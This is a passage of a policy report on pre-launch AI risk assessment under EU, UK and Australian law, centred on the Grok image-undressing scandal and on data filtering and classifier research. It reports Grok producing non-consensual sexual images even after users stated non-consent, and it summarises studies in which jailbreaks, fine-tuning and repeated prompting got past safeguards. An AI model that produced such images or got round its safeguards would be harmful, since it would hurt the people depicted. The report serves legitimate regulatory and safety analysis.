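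Under the guidelines, a platform should assess the risks to children before it makes an AI chatbot available to them. The chatbot should not turn on automatically, and the platform should not push children to use it. The platform should warn children, in language they understand, that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person and that its answers can be wrong. It should also not use the chatbot to nudge children into spending money.

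Most of this advice concerns defaults and warnings. The rule against switching a chatbot on automatically is the most valuable part because it protects children who would never open the settings menu. Warnings do much less, since a lonely 13-year-old may know that her companion is a machine and still depend on it. The guidelines include little about what a chatbot should do once a child has talked to it every night for a month.

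Article 28 also does not cover many important chatbots. It applies to platforms but not search engines, so it does not obviously apply to ChatGPT, although OpenAI will have to assess risks to minors under Article 34. A companion app that offers only private conversations is not a platform either. Even if Nomi let users publish characters, its staff of seven would probably exempt it as a small company.

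The Commission announced in February 2026 that it would review the guidelines. According to Pingen, the review is part of a plan against cyberbullying and is meant to strengthen platforms' duties to keep children away from harmful content. That emphasis would help children bullied by classmates more than children who have become attached to a chatbot.

### Who decides whether a feature's impact is "critical"?

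The pre-launch duty is seriously weakened because the Act does not define "critical impact" and the company makes the first judgement about its own feature. The company has commercial reasons to decide the impact will be modest, because an assessment takes time and produces a document that regulators can later use against it.

The EU's wording also sets a higher bar than the UK's "significant" change or the Australian draft's "new or additional risks". It has two further problems when a company applies it to AI:

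- It measures the impact on the risks "identified" under Article 34. A platform that overlooked emotional dependence in its yearly assessment could claim that a new companion has no critical impact on any risk on its list.
- It refers to deploying "functionalities". A platform that replaces the model behind an existing chatbot could argue that it has added no functionality at all, even if the new model is much more flattering or much easier to persuade to break its rules.

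Neither argument should succeed, because Article 34 requires companies to identify risks diligently, and a company should not benefit from doing so poorly. But a company could use either argument to justify launching a feature and defending the decision afterwards.

*The Commission Moves on Grok*, an article in the European media law journal MediaLaws, leaves open whether adding generative AI to a platform's core features always requires a new assessment. It argues that AI summaries, image generators and chatbots probably need one when they affect how harmful content is made or spread, and that companies should reassess them after significant updates. Requiring an assessment every time would be simple to enforce, but it would treat a tool that cleans up video captions the same as an AI companion for teenagers. A better rule might start with features that have caused trouble before, such as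 memory, image editing or unprompted messages, and require any company that launches one without an assessment to explain why in writing.

For now, the Commission mainly checks a company's judgement after the fact. In the TikTok Lite case, it demanded the risk assessment within a day, which helps show whether one already exists. In the Grok proceedings, it is examining whether X assessed the risks of the chatbot's features before deploying them. The Board's yearly reports on recurring risks also make it harder for a company to claim that a problem was unforeseeable.

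The Commission also compares companies' risk assessments with its own evidence. Its decision against the shopping platform Temu relied partly on a mystery shopping exercise in which a high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. *The Commission takes the lead*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, reports that Temu had underestimated how often shoppers would come across illegal goods and had not properly assessed how its design helped to spread them. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that risk assessments "are not box-ticking exercises". Chapman reports that the Commission also fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal products effectively.

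Those cases show that a company cannot protect itself simply by writing an optimistic assessment. The same method would work on a chatbot, with test accounts instead of mystery shoppers. But it works only after launch, when the harm may already have happened, which is why the pre-launch duty exists. The Commission stepped in only a few weeks after TikTok Lite became available, but a badly designed companion chatbot could hold millions of conversations with children in that time.

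## What does the Grok case show?

The Grok case is the best test so far of whether regulators will penalise a company for launching a risky AI feature without assessing it first. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk's social network, X, has included Grok in its service since 2024, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In the last days of 2025, X added a feature that people used to undress women and children in photographs. Almost a year later, neither Ofcom nor the European Commission has decided whether X broke the law.

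### From launch to restrictions

On 29 December 2025, X introduced the feature, which altered photos of real people. The Independent reports that it could remove their clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users needed only a picture and a few words, and that some of the images showed children being physically harmed.

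People could make these images through Grok's own account on X, so the same service produced and spread them. Musk's companies then added restrictions in stages.

| Date | Restriction | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying users could use the feature | Subscribers could still undress people |
| 14 January | No user could edit real people into revealing clothing | The standalone Grok app reportedly still undressed people |
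| Mid-January | X blocked some functions in places where the content is illegal | The block depends on where the user appears to be |
| Announced 14 October | X closed a gap that let some unverified accounts see age-restricted pornography | The gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok |
| Announced 14 October | People with UK internet addresses could no longer view, make or share pornography in the Grok app | A VPN gets around it |

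The first restriction did little for victims. It reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature, but it did not protect a woman if a subscriber uploaded her photo.

The second was much more substantial. PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* quotes X's announcement, which gave bikinis as an example of revealing clothing and applied the rule to paying subscribers too. City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues* describes the location-based blocks that came with it. But the rule covered only Grok on X, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes reports that the separate Grok app could still be used to undress people in images. Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* covers the October block on pornography in that app and notes that a VPN easily bypasses it.

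Reuters tested Grok and found that it still made such images, even when users said outright that the people in the photos had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). This is a worse failure than being fooled by a disguised request, because the users had given Grok an explicit reason to refuse. The test does not show how much the restrictions helped overall. Measuring that would require the share of requests that Grok refused, ideally for the same prompts before and after 14 January.

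### How many images did Grok make?

In one of two analyses published on 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised images of adults or children, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over the period, or 190 a minute.

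The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate than CCDH. It found that over nine days, at least 41% of posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. The Independent reports that almost 2 million of CCDH's 3 million images showed women, so most of the gap between the two estimates comes from whom each analysis counted.

Because the random sample is so large, the sampling error in CCDH's total is only about 30,000 images either way. The judgement about what counts as "sexualised" affects the total far more. An image can be sexualised without being illegal, so neither figure is a count of offences.

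CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is less certain. It implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, which gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000 even if CCDH classified every one correctly. Even 18,000 in 11 days would be appalling. Age is also hard to judge in an AI-generated picture. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. CCDH described images that "appear to depict children", and some of those may fall outside the legal definition of abuse material.

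On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, according to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. That is only about 30 images, but it shows that blocking new edits did not by itself remove images already posted.

### X's position

X first put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January, its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). Musk said Grok refuses requests for anything illegal and suggested that "adversarial hacking" was behind the images (AJ Bell, *UK welcomes new Grok restrictions after outcry over deepfakes*). When British politicians raised the possibility of banning X, he called that an attack on free speech (Sky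 News, *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'*, 2026).

The users who typed the prompts share the blame, and many may have committed crimes. But a safety-by-design duty exists because a company can foresee that some users will behave badly. Hacking through elaborate tricks might explain a few of the images, but it can't plausibly explain millions in 11 days from a feature that accepted ordinary requests.

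Musk's free speech objection is stronger against a ban on X than against a safeguard in Grok. Preventing Grok from undressing strangers in images restricts very little speech, while blocking X in the UK would stop millions of people who never used Grok from posting there. Ofcom (2026) acknowledged on 3 February that the law sets a high bar for a blocking order, partly because of the effect on freedom of expression.

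### What the regulators are asking

Ofcom and the Commission are investigating the same events under laws that divide them up differently.

| | Ofcom | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 12 January 2026 | 26 January 2026 |
| Legal basis | Online Safety Act, originally including sections 9 to 12 | Digital Services Act, including Articles 34 and 35 |
| Main question | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal images spreading, and remove them quickly? | Did X assess and reduce the risks of Grok's features, and report on them before launch? |
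| Evidence sought | Answers to legally binding requests, and an audit of X and Grok | X's internal documents, with further requests, interviews and inspections possible |
| Latest status | Narrowed on 14 October, with no provisional decision | Undecided on 3 December |

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its case a week later. Its launch announcement included the duty to reassess risks before significantly changing a service. In February and March, it ran a "behavioural audit" in which staff used accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. The audit lets Ofcom compare X's answers with what the service does, but it began a month after X's main restriction, so it cannot show what users could do at the start of January.

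Ofcom's case has a large gap because it concerns the spread of the images on X and leaves out much of their creation. When the scandal broke, UK law made it a crime to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, but creating one, or asking for one, became a crime only on 6 February. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the international law firm Simmons & Simmons, points out that creation was not yet a "priority" offence under the Online Safety Act, the kind that companies must work to prevent. Ofcom also said it could not investigate illegal images that people made in the standalone Grok app. It was considering a separate case against xAI, but only over age checks for pornography.

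The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, does not face this difficulty. On 3 February it opened its own investigation into both X and xAI, covering how they developed and deployed Grok. It is examining whether they built in appropriate safeguards against making harmful images from people's personal data. This may be the UK case that comes closest to judging Grok's design.

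The Commission used the Digital Services Act partly because the EU's AI Act was not yet fully in force, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. It relied instead on Grok's close connection to X, which it already supervised. Earlier in January it had ordered X to keep all documents about Grok until the end of 2026, as Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role* (2026) reports. It also widened an older investigation into how X recommends posts, because X was switching to a recommender system based on Grok. If X made no meaningful changes, the Commission could impose temporary measures while it investigated, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

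eSafety's part is much less clear. JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X* lists Australia among the places that had cracked down on AI deepfakes, which is evidence of activity there but not of a formal case against X. Australian law would suit such a case well. eSafety's industry standard applies whether or not anyone shares the images, so it could well cover the standalone Grok app, which Ofcom could barely touch.

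### What Ofcom announced on 14 October

Ofcom narrowed the case in its update of 14 October. It had found that unverified accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X under certain conditions. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside its questions about X's duties to children. Ofcom made no finding on those duties and may return to them. The rest of the case concerns illegal content, including how X handles complaints about it.

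The News International describes this as a new phase in which Ofcom will decide whether X met its duties. A decision may still take some time, because Ofcom is gathering more evidence and has not issued a provisional notice of contravention. That notice would set out Ofcom's case, and X could reply before a final decision. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

Narrowing the case makes sense if it produces a decision sooner, since the scandal was mainly about intimate images and child abuse material. But it means Ofcom may never rule on whether X properly considered what Grok would expose children to.

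### Is a missing assessment a breach in itself?

The wording of both the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that a company can break the law by failing to assess risks, even if no harm follows. The UK Act makes risk assessment a separate duty from preventing illegal content. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) likewise lists two sets of obligations. X must assess and reduce systemic risks diligently. It must also carry out a specific assessment of any Grok feature with a critical impact on X's risks, and send it to the Commission, before deploying the feature. X could therefore breach the second obligation even if Grok had never harmed anyone.

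The evidence against X looks strong. heise online reports that X carried out no risk assessment before integrating Grok, and Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. These omissions don't prove that X never wrote a pre-launch assessment, since that would be a separate document, but it would be odd for a company to assess a feature carefully before launch and then leave it out of the yearly report.

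Vergnolle studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok. She found that Grok comes in three variants and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a "related system". In her view, X must assess it either way, even if it argues that Grok belongs to another company. She wants the Commission to say clearly that platforms cannot choose to leave integrated services out of their assessments. Her conclusion is hard to dispute for the photo-editing feature, which people used on X itself.

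X might also argue that the feature's impact was not "critical", or that nobody could have predicted what happened. On the second point, MediaLaws notes that fake pornography of real people was already a widely discussed risk of generative AI. A company adding a photo editor to a network with an enormous audience should have considered that risk when it began planning the feature.

The harder question is which launch needed the assessment. X integrated Grok in 2024 but released the photo-editing feature in December 2025. If the Commission finds fault only with the original integration, companies will still not know whether they must assess each major upgrade. A finding about the December release would be far more useful, because companies now release most AI features as updates to existing chatbots.

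Even a clear ruling would not ensure that companies assess risks well. Vergnolle reports that in one of its assessments, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and considered it under control. If X had assessed the photo editor the same way, it might have written a report, rated the risk as low and launched on the same day. She also cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Character.AI, by comparison, had 37 safety staff. A team of three could run a basic test of a photo editor in an afternoon, but it could not have kept up with the misuse after launch.

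### Do later fixes count in X's favour?

So far, X's fixes have affected what regulators investigate more than whether they investigate. Ofcom welcomed the January restrictions but kept its case open. It dropped a line of inquiry because of the October fix, but that fix was largely unrelated to Grok.

Ofcom's other cases suggest that timing and cooperation matter a great deal. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a law firm's running list of developments, describes two from September 2026. After Ofcom raised concerns about the file-sharing service Transfer.it, its owner, Mega, redid the risk assessment and added a tool that recognises known abuse images. Ofcom took no further action. The pornography site Xgroovy added age checks that could have met the legal standard, but Ofcom still fined it £700,000 for its earlier failure and £30,000 for not answering a request for information on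 time.

X falls somewhere between the two. It introduced its main restriction quickly, nine days after Ofcom first contacted it. But Mega fixed its service before Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and X's users had already made an enormous number of images by the time X acted.

In a separate case, the Commission kept a fine against X in place even after accepting the company's plans to fix the breaches. It fined X €120 million in late 2025, partly over blue checkmarks that it considered deceptive, and accepted X's proposed remedies in July 2026, as reported in Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department, and the Commission said in September that it would defend its decision, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

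Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*, notes that the Commission could also settle the Grok case by accepting commitments from X if the company remedies the failings. A settlement would avoid years of litigation but, as with TikTok Lite, could end the case without a ruling on what X should have done before launch, which is the question other companies most need answered.

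A fix can reduce future harm, but the company has still failed to assess the risks before launch if it skipped that step. The fix can also weaken its defence. X announced its block on undressing real people 16 days after releasing the feature, so it would struggle to argue that such a block was impossible or unaffordable in December. The fairest approach is probably to reduce the penalty for companies that act promptly but still find them in breach. If a fix erased the breach, a company could launch without safeguards, enjoy the attention and add them only when a regulator contacted it. But giving no credit for fixes would leave a company under investigation with less reason to protect people during the year or more that a decision can take.

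EU lawmakers have meanwhile banned companies from putting AI systems on the market without reasonable measures to prevent non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced its existing ones. She has a point about X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. The ban adds more for standalone image generators, because most are too small or too private for the Commission to demand a risk assessment from them.

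## How can anyone tell a designed-in safeguard from a later addition?

None of the laws behind these duties defines the difference between a designed-in safeguard and a later addition. Article 25 of UK data protection law comes closest, but it gives no way of proving when a safeguard was added. Regulators need a way to prove this because a company under investigation has an incentive to describe its safeguards as part of the original plan, and the product itself may not show when they were added. For example, an output filter behaves the same whether engineers planned it for a year or bought it the week after a scandal.

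### Six signs

Most design decisions leave traces in documents, in software history or in the way a service behaves. Six are worth checking.

1. The company recorded the risk before launch. A dated assessment suggests that someone considered the harm while the company could still change or drop the feature. On its own this is weak evidence, since a company can write "low risk" and carry on.
2. The record changed the product. Investigators can compare the plans from before the assessment with what the company released. A dropped feature or a postponed launch is hard to fake afterwards, because a lot of people will remember it.
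3. The safeguard sits deep in the service. Of the seven layers of a generative AI service, training data is the hardest to change after launch and system instructions are among the easiest. A safeguard in the training data therefore almost always dates from before the model's release.
4. It is on by default for every user and every route into the model, including the interface that other businesses pay to use.
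5. It survives updates. The company reruns the same safety tests whenever it replaces the model, and a worse result stops the update.
6. Someone had the authority to delay the release for safety reasons, and preferably has used it.

The second sign deserves the most weight because it shows that the assessment affected the design. A company that designed well from the start may lack this sign because it found little to change, but it should be able to show which riskier options it rejected. The safeguard's layer deserves the least weight because a company can plan an outer filter from the start, and an inner safeguard can do very little.

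Outsiders can check defaults and updates by opening a new account and running the same prompts before and after each release. Establishing the other signs mostly requires internal documents and interviews, so a regulator or a court usually has to do it.

### Two image generators with the same filter

Alder and Birch are invented companies. Each runs an image generator that can edit users' photos, and both use the same output filter from the same supplier. The filter stops 98% of attempts to undress people in images.

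| Sign | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk recorded before launch | Yes, three months before | No, the earliest record is an email about a newspaper story |
| Record changed the product | Alder held back photo editing until the filter was ready | Nothing changed until Birch bought the filter, 12 days after launch |
| Layer | Output filter | Output filter |
| Default | On for everyone | On for the website, but business customers must switch it on |
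| Updates | Alder reruns 5,000 test prompts before each new model | Birch replaced the model without retesting |
| Authority to delay | The head of safety, who delayed photo editing by three weeks | The head of growth, whose bonus depends on new users |

A tester who tried both websites on an ordinary day, before Birch replaced its model, would find no difference. But suppose each service receives 10,000 attempts a day to undress someone. Alder's filter misses 200 of them. Birch had no filter for 12 days, so it produced 120,000 images, as many as Alder's filter would miss in 600 days. If Birch's filter then catches only 90% of attempts with the new model, and Birch takes 30 days to notice, that adds 24,000 images that a retest could have prevented.

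X's staged restrictions on Grok resemble Birch's history much more than Alder's.

The label shouldn't be permanent, though. If Birch spends the next year retesting its filter, turning it on for business customers and giving its safety staff a veto, the filter will be as much a part of the service as Alder's, but Birch will still be responsible for the first 12 days.

A late safeguard counts against a company only if the company could have foreseen the harm when it launched. If people started using both generators for a kind of fraud that nobody had thought of, both companies would need a new safeguard, and whichever added it faster would deserve credit.

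### Does filtering the training data work better?

The usual argument for designing safety in is that it works better than adding it later. For AI, the purest form of designed-in safety is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

The most encouraging experiment concerned biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). A keyword search flagged any document with two or more terms linked to dangerous biology. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a less strict version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, which cut deletions in that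 stage from about 9% to 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The researchers then gave the models a public multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge, with questions that are not dangerous themselves. The filtered models did poorly on it but did not get noticeably worse at unrelated subjects. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, and attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within a few hundred steps of this fine-tuning. The filtered models, however, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

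However, the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, helped prevent this, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information. The models were also small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered version scored about 50% on a test where guessing scores 25%, so a frontier model might behave differently.

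Deleting whole documents wastes good material, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless texts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing only the unwanted tokens. It tests this method on medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering damaged other abilities less than deleting documents did, and it worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Most frontier labs already do some basic filtering, according to the paper.

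Filtering did much less to control images of children. A model trained on both images of children and adult pornography can combine the two even if its training data contained no abuse material, so child safety groups advise removing images of children from training sets that contain sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow such recommendations.

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing images of children from training data works as a safeguard. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions in the largest training sets. They then trained image generators on filtered data and tried to get a picture of a child wearing glasses, a lawful substitute for abuse material.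 At most 12 prompts were enough to produce one with high probability, though the children looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children, a filtered model needed about as few prompts as an unfiltered one. Fine-tuning could restore the ability even when the filtering had been perfect. The filtered models were also worse at innocent requests, such as a picture of a playground.

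Twelve prompts is a very low barrier. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For 12 attempts to give a 95% chance, *r* must be about 22%. If a stronger safeguard cut *r* to 0.1%, a user would need about 3,000 attempts for the same chance, and the company would have 3,000 opportunities to notice and close the account. Safeguards in different layers can reinforce each other this way only while the model runs on the company's own servers.

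The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Expert knowledge of dangerous viruses is rare, and a model probably can't work it out from the rest of biology. Children appear in a huge number of photographs, and a model needs few examples to relearn what they look like. A chatbot that coaches a 14-year-old to skip meals is probably closer to the second case, because the coaching takes no rare knowledge and much of the harm comes from the encouragement.

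### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the idea to a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it promised to publish by 4 November. Moonshot announced the curbs on the model's hacking ability as fears grew that AI could greatly boost hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

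This looks like a designed-in safeguard. Moonshot measured the hazard before it released the weights and changed the training as a result, and every copy of the model includes the change. Yet the model kept most of its ability. The filtering doubled its failure rate on the test but removed only 9.5 of the 57.5 points it had gained over Kimi K3.

The filtering may have come too late to do more. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training, so it presumably kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Kimi K3 had learned a fair amount. In British and American government tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. A more basic difficulty is that finding a flaw in software takes much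 the same skill as fixing one, which limits how much hacking ability a company can remove from a model it wants to be excellent at programming.

Maier praises Moonshot's frankness about this, and the figures it published are valuable because, without them, outsiders would have known only that Moonshot had filtered its data. Many would have assumed the hacking problem was under control.

### Filters around the model

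Separate input and output classifiers, some of which work very well, are the obvious example of an added safeguard, because a company can attach them to a model it finished long ago.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one such system. The researchers trained its input and output classifiers on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous answers, the system reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

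Determined people could still get through. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels. Its follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes a version that costs far less to run and refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That version is harder to classify as built-in or added later, because some of its detectors read the main model's internal activity, but engineers added them after training the model.

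The figures for classifiers and data filtering are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models, attacks and harms, but each method has fairly clear strengths. Classifiers suit a service offered through a website or app. They can catch a dangerous answer even when the information came from a search tool, and a company can update them soon after someone finds a new trick. They offer no protection once a user has downloaded the weights, because the user can run the model without the classifiers. Data filtering is much slower to change, but its effect stays with every copy of the model.

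### What a legal test should ask

A law that counted only safeguards inside the model would get some cases badly wrong. Moonshot would pass with a change that left most of the hacking ability in place, while a company whose classifiers stopped 95% of previously successful attacks would fail. Many deployers could never comply, because they license their models and control only the outer layers.

Timing alone is not a much better test. If a rule counted only safeguards present at launch, a company could include a weak filter just to comply, and it would get no credit for adding a better one a year later.

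Regulators would do better to judge a company's process separately from its safeguards. They should first ask whether the company looked for foreseeable harm while it could still change the product. Useful evidence includes the company's records, the changes it made as a result, and whether anyone had the authority to delay release. A later fix does not make up for a failure to look. Regulators should then test whether the safeguards work now against the misuse that people are likely to attempt, and it hardly matters when the company added them. The UK and EU laws already separate the duty to assess risks from the duty to reduce them, so regulators could take this approach without new legislation.

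The layer still matters when anyone can download the model. A regulator should then give almost no credit for a filter that users can delete.

### Design defects in US courts

American courts ask a similar question when people sue over harm from a product. An influential summary of the law, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), treats a design as defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The person suing usually has to show that the alternative was practical when the company sold the product and would have prevented or reduced the harm. For a companion chatbot, the alternative might be an age check or a rule that ends role play when a user mentions suicide.

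This approach avoids much of the difficulty over timing and position. A jury has to decide only whether the company could have had a safeguard, not whether it planned one, and a rival's safer product can be strong evidence that it could. California's rules favor plaintiffs even more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), if a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

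Product liability law traditionally covers physical objects, not ideas, so a court must first accept that a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of the teenager whose Character.AI companion was based on a *Game of Thrones* character. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle that case and several others brought by families, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

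*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that sues technology companies, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California with other lawyers before adding four more on 14 October 2026. California's courts have combined many of the earlier cases into one coordinated proceeding. In one of the new suits, which concerns the death of a 15-year-old, Tech Justice Law (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes an earlier case in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

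Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The October state suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, a charge that states can pursue without proving a design defect. But the states also allege that the company rushed from one release to the next with too little testing, and that users can easily get around some of its safeguards. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states also treat some models' flattery and human-like emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent. If the states can prove this, some of the harm came from features that OpenAI chose to include, and adding a filter would only partly address it.

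Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a fix made after an injury to prove that the product was defective or the company negligent. The rule is meant to stop companies from delaying repairs for fear of giving plaintiffs evidence. Plaintiffs can use the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the company denies it. For example, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his death. If the company told a federal court that such controls had been impractical, the family could cite them as evidence that they were feasible.

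The rule excludes only changes made after the injury. If a company adds a filter in March, after launch, a family can use it as evidence in a case about harm that happened in June. California's equivalent rule is narrower. The state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability claims, in which the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. Families in the California proceeding may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safeguards to support a claim of defective design, though not a claim of negligence. These American rules do not bind Ofcom or the European Commission, which can treat a later fix as evidence of what a company could have done at launch.

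### When the test itself is a crime

Records of testing before launch are among the best evidence that a company designed safety in. For child sexual abuse material, companies have been unable to run the most direct test. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that making or possessing such an image is a crime in the UK even if the purpose is to check a safeguard, so most companies have relied on indirect and imperfect methods. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament states that developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked. For legal and ethical reasons, Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a substitute, but a safeguard that performs well on that substitute may not perform well on actual abuse material.

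The UK's solution is a legal defence for authorised testers, which the minister Lord Hanson presented to the House of Lords (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, said ministers would be able to choose AI developers and charities as testers, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove abuse images online.

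Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers create the defence through regulations. They can charge fees, attach conditions and make it an offence to break them. This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but a company that generates a test image before ministers have made the regulations and authorised it can still be prosecuted.

The defence can also cover tests for extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults, including tests of whether a photo editor will undress people. The offence of creating a fake intimate image applies only if the person shown has not consented, so a company has the easier option of testing its editor on photos of adult volunteers, which it does not have for children.

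AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. A start-up will probably have to rely on tests by the model's developer or a charity, and will need to know which version they tested. The Act allows testing but does not require it. When ministers announced the plan, some campaigners argued that more was needed, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. AISI and the child safety organisation Thorn have published a protocol with safe-by-design principles for developers and measures for sites that host models. But AISI accepts that checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people download and run themselves.

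Section 72 creates a separate offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating child abuse images. It carries up to five years in prison but was not yet in force in August 2026. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The factsheet describes a webpage linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims.

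A regulator should not treat a lack of direct tests as a sign that a company added safety as an afterthought. It can ask for evidence that is lawful to produce. For example, a company can search its training data for known abuse images and test whether its model will generate adult nudity. If the model can depict both children and sexual content, the company should be able to explain why it kept both abilities and what stops users from combining them.

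## What documents do regulators accept as evidence?

The UK, the EU and Australia all want companies to put their risk assessments in writing. A regulator can use such a document as a dated statement of what the company knew and planned to do, and compare it with what happened next, but should not accept it as proof that a service is safe.

### What each law requires in writing

The Australian column follows the September 2026 draft of the digital duty of care, apart from the penalty, which Parliament later raised.

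| | UK: Online Safety Act | EU: Digital Services Act | Australia: digital duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Every aspect of each risk assessment, the safeguards in use and any departures from a code | A report on systemic risks and the measures against them, plus an independent audit | Every reasonably foreseeable risk, whom it could affect, and how well each safeguard should work and why |
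| Timing | Written during the assessment, reviewed at least yearly, updated before a significant change | At least yearly, and before launching a feature with a critical impact | Yearly, and before a change that could add risk |
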